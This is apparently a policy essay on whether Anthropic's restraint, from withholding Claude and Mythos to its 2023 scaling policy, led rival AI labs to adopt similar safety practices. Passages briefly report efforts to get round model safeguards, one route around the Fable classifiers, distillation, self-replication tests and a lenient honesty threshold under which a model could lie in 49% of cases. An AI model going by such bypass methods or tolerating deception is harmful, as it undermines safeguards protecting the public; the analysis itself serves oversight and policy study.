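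According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, many AI researchers thought the experiment damaged academic openness and made OpenAI's work harder to check, while people in AI policy were largely positive. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that it had been "a useful experiment". Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that it "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. OpenAI indeed had no product to lose sales on. AI21 and the Grover team also gave up little revenue, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a company would respond if holding back a model threatened its business.

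Keeping a model's weights private became standard practice, but releasing a model in progressively larger sizes did not. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, without publishing its weights. The company said this would help it stop misuse and pay for its research. Other labs might have kept their weights private even without GPT-2, since a company that publishes its weights lets everyone else sell the same product.

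### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept private

Google had a good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described one called Meena but did not release a public demo, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. In May 2021 Google demonstrated a successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to let the public try it, but executives repeatedly refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try a restricted version.

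By then De Freitas and Shazeer had left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back. Google's restraint had driven away two of its most valuable researchers, which counts against Amodei's theory that restraint helps a lab recruit. Presumably a cautious lab attracts people who share its caution but loses those who want to see their work in use.

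Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In March 2023, it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it publicly, because it did not want to speed up the field by demonstrating frontier abilities. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

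OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users within five days. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" in December, and that by January the company planned to show more than 20 new AI products and had created a "green lane" to speed up its reviews. On February 6, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it.

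### Did their restraint let OpenAI set the pace?

Google held back a chatbot for safety reasons, then weakened the reviews that had stopped it after a rival released one. It gave up its stricter standard as soon as keeping it looked expensive. Anthropic also lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot, but it and Google are still at the frontier four years later, so the setback was not permanent.

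Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back LaMDA. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answered questions directly also threatened the advertising on Google's search pages. If Google had held LaMDA back only to protect the public, ChatGPT would have given it less reason to release it, because LaMDA was no safer than before.

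OpenAI was also less reckless than this story suggests. ChatGPT was closely related to models that software developers could already use, and OpenAI called it a research preview. The company had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022, and spent more than six months testing and improving it before releasing it. ChatGPT's popularity surprised many people at OpenAI. A developer can therefore start a race unintentionally by releasing a popular product.

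Anthropic didn't announce that it was holding Claude back, which made its restraint less useful because no other developer could follow its example. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI may have rushed to beat a company that was deliberately waiting. A believable public pledge would prevent this mistake in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to wait if the others do too. But if OpenAI simply wanted to be first, an announcement from Anthropic would have confirmed that OpenAI still had time.

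Opening LaMDA to everyone in 2021 might not have been better for safety, because other companies would probably have hurried to match Google when they had less experience of controlling chatbots. Google's caution may therefore have delayed the race to release chatbots by a year or more, but it did not change the standards of the company that eventually started the race.

### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos

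Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In testing, it found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly until it had safeguards to control the model's most dangerous abilities. Instead, it gave a chosen group access so that defenders could repair software before attackers had anything similar.

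The company called this scheme Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Google and Amazon Web Services. The last two belong to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In early June it expanded the scheme to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

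Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months. He also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available. A smaller group had tested it first, and their feedback persuaded the company to limit the launch.

Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Constantin reported that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and released one to the public on June 9. Ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway, and the publicly announced hold lasted nine weeks. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for longer without presenting the delay as a special sacrifice. But Anthropic had a model ready for paying partners in April, so safety concerns probably caused most of the delay after that.

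### What Anthropic did before the public release

The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model answers it instead. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

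Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem in the month before launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the company knew they would also block harmless work. It had set them to cover most questions about biology and chemistry so it could release the model sooner.

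Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to forbid foreigners from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the government overestimated the danger, because the company's tests showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also caused more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

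Anthropic had delayed its model and added unusually strict safeguards, and the government still took it off the market while GPT-5.5 remained on sale. Rivals might conclude that caution is pointless, but they might equally conclude that releasing a strong hacking model to everyone could lead to the same order.

### What the hold cost

In the October post that Constantin reported, Amodei answered a critic by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially, and wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the listed decisions were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He does not say whether Mythos was one of those cases.

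Computing power may have been one such consideration. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity. If Anthropic could barely serve the model to its customers in June, it might have had to limit sales in April too. Holding the model back would then have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks, though Anthropic could still have sold it to some customers who were not defending critical software.

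Anthropic also earned some money while holding the model back. Partners who used up their free credits paid $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, more than twice what Fable users later paid. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes selective access as a way for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn money from hacking tools while keeping them away from criminals.

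Anthropic kept its technical lead during those months. In June it reported that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on all the tests it used, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But it lost some of the time when it could have sold a model that no competitor could match. Lost sales are a cost, but they don't by themselves make a lab fall behind in research.

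### What other developers did with similar models

| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, and roughly 200 by early June |
| April 14 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, with plans for thousands of people |
| By April 30 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The general public |
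| June 9 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | The general public, with risky requests going to a weaker model |
| July 21 | Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |
| October 23 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The general public, with downloadable weights from November 4 |

OpenAI responded within a week of the Mythos announcement, but with looser rules. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives people more powerful tools once they prove who they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in security. He had a point, because defenders outside Anthropic's small group had to protect their systems without the best tool for finding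 flaws in them.

OpenAI restricted only the version of its model that it had trained to refuse fewer hacking questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI expected its existing safeguards to be good enough for more powerful general models. By the end of April the public could use GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute found about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both could also complete a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defences.

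Graham's estimate of six months was therefore much too long. Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, that people could already use a comparable model. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 with its own safeguards, but it judged a model with similar abilities fit for general release more than five weeks before Anthropic did.

Google was stricter with its specialised model in July. It limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners and published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). But Google built this model on Flash, one of its cheaper models, and offered some of the same security features in its public Gemini models (Google DeepMind, 2026). A company gives up less by holding back a specialised tool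 than by holding back its best general model, as Anthropic did.

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyberattacks from the data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot publishes its weights, so it could not restrict access as the others had. Removing the material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

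That reduces the danger modestly, but it matters that a developer of open-weight models accepted any loss of performance for safety. The loss is also harder to reverse than a hold on a model's release. Anthropic can lift a restriction in a day, while anyone who wants to restore Kimi's missing skills has to find suitable data and train the model further.

### Copying Anthropic, answering the same risk or obeying governments?

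OpenAI had the idea of restricted access before Anthropic announced Mythos. It had launched its trusted-access programme two months earlier, in February, as another post by Willison (2026) noted. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. Anthropic may have affected when OpenAI expanded its programme a week later, and it gave OpenAI a strict policy to compare with its own.

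Anthropic's practice later became more like OpenAI's. By June both companies offered the public a model with safeguards and gave vetted users a less restricted version. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2, the latest version, through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had always hoped to release Mythos-level models widely once it had good enough safeguards, so this wasn't necessarily a retreat. Both labs were trying to give defenders access without giving it to attackers, and they could have reached the same solution independently.

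Every leading lab also faced the same problem at about the same time because of how the technology developed. The UK AI Security Institute thinks hacking skills increasingly appear as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. A lab that builds a better programming assistant therefore also gets a model that is better at hacking, and has to decide what to do about it whether or not a rival has set an example.

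Google is more likely to have learned from Anthropic. It had used Mythos Preview for three months as a Glasswing partner before it restricted its own model, and like Anthropic, it said it wanted to give defenders a "head start". But that phrase is common, and the US government had also acted in the meantime. President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI on June 2, and ten days later the government forced Fable 5 off the market. Any lab with a strong hacking model would have noticed these actions. Google might have adopted the same policy if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April and criminals had misused it.

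Government pressure does not explain OpenAI's behaviour in April, because the order came later. But Anthropic may have influenced Google indirectly through that pressure. Anthropic briefed federal agencies about Mythos around the time of the announcement and worked with officials as they developed the order. Its willingness to delay a valuable product showed how seriously it took the danger, which may have helped persuade officials to act. They would also have had their own tests and the GPT-5.5 results to consider.

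Moonshot's motives are the least clear. It said it wanted to limit misuse, and the US order did not bind a Chinese lab. It could have learned of the danger from Mythos, but its own model's 90.5% score would have been enough warning. It could also have drawn on public research. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published evidence that removing dangerous biology from training data makes that knowledge hard to restore. If Moonshot used such work, free methods influenced it more than any company's pledge did.

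These cases suggest that labs can adopt the same broad practice without agreeing on how strict to be. All four developers limited hacking abilities in some way, but only Anthropic kept its best general model from the public for months, and OpenAI released a comparable model during that time.

### Why a release hold is easier to copy than a training hold

A lab can continue its research during a release hold. Suppose Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B. If A keeps a new model private for three months but continues training the next one, it stays four months ahead in research. If it stops training for those three months, its lead shrinks to one month. A rival that copies a release hold therefore risks losing sales, but it doesn't risk its position at the frontier as it would by copying a training hold.

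The lab's engineers can also use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments, with computing power that would otherwise have served the public. Holding back a model can therefore help a lab build its next one, which gives rivals a reason to do the same but does little to slow the race.

A lab can also decide more easily when to end a release hold than when to end a training pause. Anthropic was waiting for safeguards against misuse, and it could measure how often its classifiers failed. A lab that stops training because it can't yet control a future model must wait for progress on a less well-defined problem. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a company is secretly training one.

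This may be why Anthropic used the same tool again in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

But a release hold does not protect anyone from a model that causes harm inside the lab or escapes from it. It doesn't always prevent outsiders from getting access, either. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. A long hold also gives independent researchers less chance to find a model's faults, unless the lab invites them in.

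### How open-weight models limit what a hold can achieve

Holding back a dangerous ability works only until someone else offers it without effective safeguards. Open-weight models make that almost inevitable, since anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about half a year in cybersecurity. The lag in general ability is shorter. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models in December.

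Events since April fit these estimates. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in early October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about six months after Project Glasswing launched, at the short end of Graham's range. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as the leading ones when its users gave it more help.

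The value of holding back a model therefore depends on what defenders do before other developers catch up. Suppose organisations with early access fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. They will have fixed 19% after two months and 47% after six. If another developer published a comparable model with weak safeguards after three weeks, over 90% of the flaws would still be in place. Anthropic had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the time it launched Glasswing, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

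Holding back a model can also slow the developer's followers. Just Security notes that Chinese labs have partly kept up by distilling American models. They cannot easily distill a model that only 50 organisations can use. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it tried to preserve some of this advantage by sending suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. The followers still have their own researchers and can learn from other companies' public models, including GPT-5.5. Anthropic could make Mythos harder to copy, but it couldn't keep similar abilities scarce once OpenAI was selling them.

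## The spread of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy and whether companies kept their pledges

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after seeing what the model could do. A company uses a scaling policy to make such decisions in advance. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, eleven other companies had published similar documents, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to turn the idea into law. The spread of these policies is probably Amodei's best example of a race to the top, so it matters how much of Anthropic's policy his rivals copied and whether they did so because of Anthropic.

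### How the 2023 policy worked

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP; Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs.

| Level | Which models | Main safeguards |
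|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited extent | Much stronger security, and testing in which experts fail to get dangerous help from the model |
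| ASL-4 and above | Undefined in 2023 | Anthropic had to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models |

The policy required some safeguards, mainly against theft of the weights, before Anthropic trained a model at a given level. Others, mainly against misuse, had to be in place before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

One of the ASL-3 thresholds concerned self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed tasks this would require, and a model reached the threshold if it had a 50% success rate on them. Anthropic promised to run tests every three months and each time a model's effective compute quadrupled. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train the model if training methods had not improved.

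Anthropic designed its tests to give an early warning, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and gets the warning only at the next test, at 396 units, which is still well short of 600.

Suppose a model succeeds at 55% of the self-replication tasks. If the ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic turns on that security and continues training. If not, it stops training and checks whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic writes better tests, gets its board to approve the change, and resumes training. If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the weights and a foreign government could do so only at significant expense. If the model has already passed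 the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said it would judge a model's danger by comparison with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' models, because otherwise each lab could justify a dangerous model by pointing to another lab's.

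Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the tests after a false alarm. This was the policy's weak point, because the pause depended on the company's honesty and on tests that gave clear results.

Once Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement of the policy's third version that it took the cautious option and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Earlier that month, it had also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its log of changes. Because the safeguards were ready, the company didn't have to choose between pausing and breaking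 its promise.

### From one policy to twelve

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
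| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |

OpenAI's first framework rated each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories of danger, as Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* reported. Like Anthropic, OpenAI set thresholds for both release and further development. It would release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated "high" or below. Google DeepMind's first framework also described dangerous levels of capability, but it was partly a plan, which the company aimed to put into effect by early 2025.

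In Seoul, companies promised governments that they would write such documents. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish the details. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

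### What the other companies left out

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve published policies and counted how many contained each common element.

| Element | Policies that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| Security for the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
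| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Every company copied the parts that describe ordinary good practice, such as protecting a released model from misuse, but fewer copied the parts that could stop a project. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had conditions for halting both deployment and development. All 20 Seoul signatories had promised to halt both if they could not control the risk, so fewer than a third had put the whole promise into a published policy.

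METR's count is also generous, because some of the halting conditions are weak. Microsoft's is fairly direct. If the company finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. G42 will pause development if it cannot achieve the security that a model requires. OpenAI's current framework calls for a halt to development only at the "Critical" level, and only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The passage from Google DeepMind's framework that METR counts does not mention halting. It gives examples of when Google would consider a risk acceptable, such as when a model's security matches what others apply to similar models.

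Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it can't reduce the risk. If a rival already sells a model that could help with the same attack, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and Meta could argue that its promise doesn't apply. Meta copied the idea of a pause from Anthropic but left out the protection against a race to the bottom, which Anthropic had written into its 2023 footnote to prevent this argument.

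A company can also adopt a threshold but make it very lenient. xAI will deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Most companies don't offer a threshold this precise and easy to check, but a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass.

### Did Anthropic cause the others to publish?

In its 2026 retrospective, Anthropic repeats Amodei's claim that other companies followed its policy within a few months, and names OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was first and that many companies modelled their frameworks on its policy. But several other influences in 2023 could have led to the same documents.

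Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had been developing the idea of a scaling policy and advising several organisations before Anthropic published its own. Anthropic thanked them in the policy. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said the Alignment Research Center, which housed ARC Evals, had first suggested the idea. A week after Anthropic published, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what such a policy should contain, including a readiness to pause. The group thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

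OpenAI could have got the idea from the same people, since the Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI had also begun something similar on its own. That October, OpenAI (2023) told the British government's summit about its Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. The board's first case was GPT-4, released six months before Anthropic's policy. But the board had no say over training, so it couldn't have ordered the kind of pause that Anthropic promised.

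In the same statement, OpenAI said it was calling its new policy a Preparedness Framework instead of a Responsible Scaling Policy because a model's abilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale. So OpenAI was thinking about scaling policies while it wrote its own, five weeks after Anthropic's came out. But this doesn't show whether Anthropic persuaded OpenAI to write a policy or only influenced what OpenAI called it.

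The White House commitments of July 2023 explain only part of what later scaling policies contained. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models for dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, which became standard subjects of those policies. But the commitments set no thresholds and included no promise to stop at any point, so those parts of the later policies came from somewhere else.

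The British government did ask for those parts in September 2023, when its technology secretary asked six companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. One of the nine subjects they were asked to cover was "responsible capability scaling", which included saying in advance when a company would slow down or pause, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Britain may also have influenced Anthropic. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomes the government's support for such policies and says it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It then writes, "This motivated the publication" of its own, but it is unclear whether "this" means the government's support or Anthropic's hope that every developer will adopt a policy.

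OpenAI would probably have published some framework by the middle of 2024 even if Anthropic had not, because METR was promoting the idea and a government was asking for it. Anthropic's example may have brought the date forward, and it showed that a commercial lab could promise a pause and stay in business. It also saved other labs work, since they could read the policy Anthropic had developed. Amodei said in his Bletchley speech that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs.

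The nine companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit were more likely responding to the summit than to Anthropic. Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, and several published their frameworks in the days before the Paris deadline. Simple imitation of a rival wouldn't explain why they finished in the same week.

The promise the companies made in Seoul closely resembles the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so Anthropic may still have influenced them through the governments. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also seems to have copied Anthropic directly. It aims to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic's 2023 policy has the same three-month interval and a sixfold safety margin. These numbers are fairly arbitrary, so Naver is unlikely to have arrived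 at both by chance. But Naver left out the condition for halting development.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Amodei's theory. Anthropic helped give the industry a format for scaling policies, and governments set the deadline that led most companies to use it. Nothing in this sequence suggests that recruits or customers forced a rival to adopt a scaling policy, although Amodei usually describes the race to the top as working through that kind of pressure.

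### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. A company scored a point for each question where its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

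The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all of them scored at least 60%. Scores were lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, which had three questions. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points.

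The study is best read as a measure of what outsiders could confirm. The public could not verify whether companies had followed through on nearly half of their commitments. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a lab with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping attackers. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, also had little to do with training frontier models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights suited them badly.

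The method can also make a company look better than it is, because the researchers excluded press reports and leaks. In its October 2023 statement, OpenAI said it planned to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that June to a new team, Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was one of the few numerical pledges in the field. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. The 20% pledge was not one of the White House commitments, but if OpenAI had broken one of those in a similar way, its score would not have fallen unless OpenAI had announced the failure.

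Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a pledge had changed anything, since large companies already had security teams and bug bounties. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. The White House didn't ask for such a report. In Seoul, OpenAI said that the new commitments aligned with steps it had already taken, which, if true, means it gave up very little by signing.

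### Missing, late and disputed documents after Seoul

The Seoul commitments had a deadline and required a public document, which made them easier to check. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the 20 signatories had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In October 2026, one of Zhipu's GLM models nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A lab can therefore sign a pledge, miss its deadline, and still get close to the frontier in at least one dangerous ability years later.

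Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 signatories and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). By then Meta had a framework, but xAI had only a draft, which it said it would replace within three months. xAI published the final version in August 2025, about three months late and a month after it released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time.

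Companies with frameworks were sometimes late to publish the safety reports meant to show how they applied them. In March 2025, Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, available to the public. It published the first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. The dispute was about whether an experimental model that anybody can use counts as released.

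In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to small failures of its own. It had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

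The three days hardly matter. The missing safety margin is more serious because the promise to stop in time depended on it. In the earlier example, removing the margin would raise the alarm threshold from 100 units to 600, and a model that passed at 599 could reach about 2,400 before the next test. Anthropic replaced the calculation with observation and rough predictions, which it considered good enough while models improved smoothly. Few other companies have published a list of their own breaches, so Anthropic may look worse than its rivals here because it is more open.

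Disagreements became more serious in 2026, as models approached the thresholds. Critics argued that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability, which on its reading determines whether the safeguards apply. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

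The same article raises the question of whether Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode required a new risk assessment. Google's framework calls for one when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. An ordinary reader would think that nearly tripling the score meets this condition, but Google decides for itself, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

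Even if companies kept these promises, the effect would be limited because the frameworks leave out so much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%. A stricter or more lenient grader would have produced different numbers, but even the best framework lacked most of what these graders looked for. Six signatories still had no policy at all.

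### What became law

Anthropic also claims that voluntary policies helped inform the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws closely resemble those policies. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and use outside evaluators. These were all common elements of the companies' own policies. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

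California had first tried a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after negotiating changes that modelled it closely on SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across US states, the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

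This supports Amodei's claim that a voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass, but it also suggests that the parts of a policy rivals don't adopt are less likely to become law. Legislators had a dozen published frameworks as precedents for a disclosure rule. They had no comparable record of labs pausing when safeguards weren't ready, and neither American law requires a pause.

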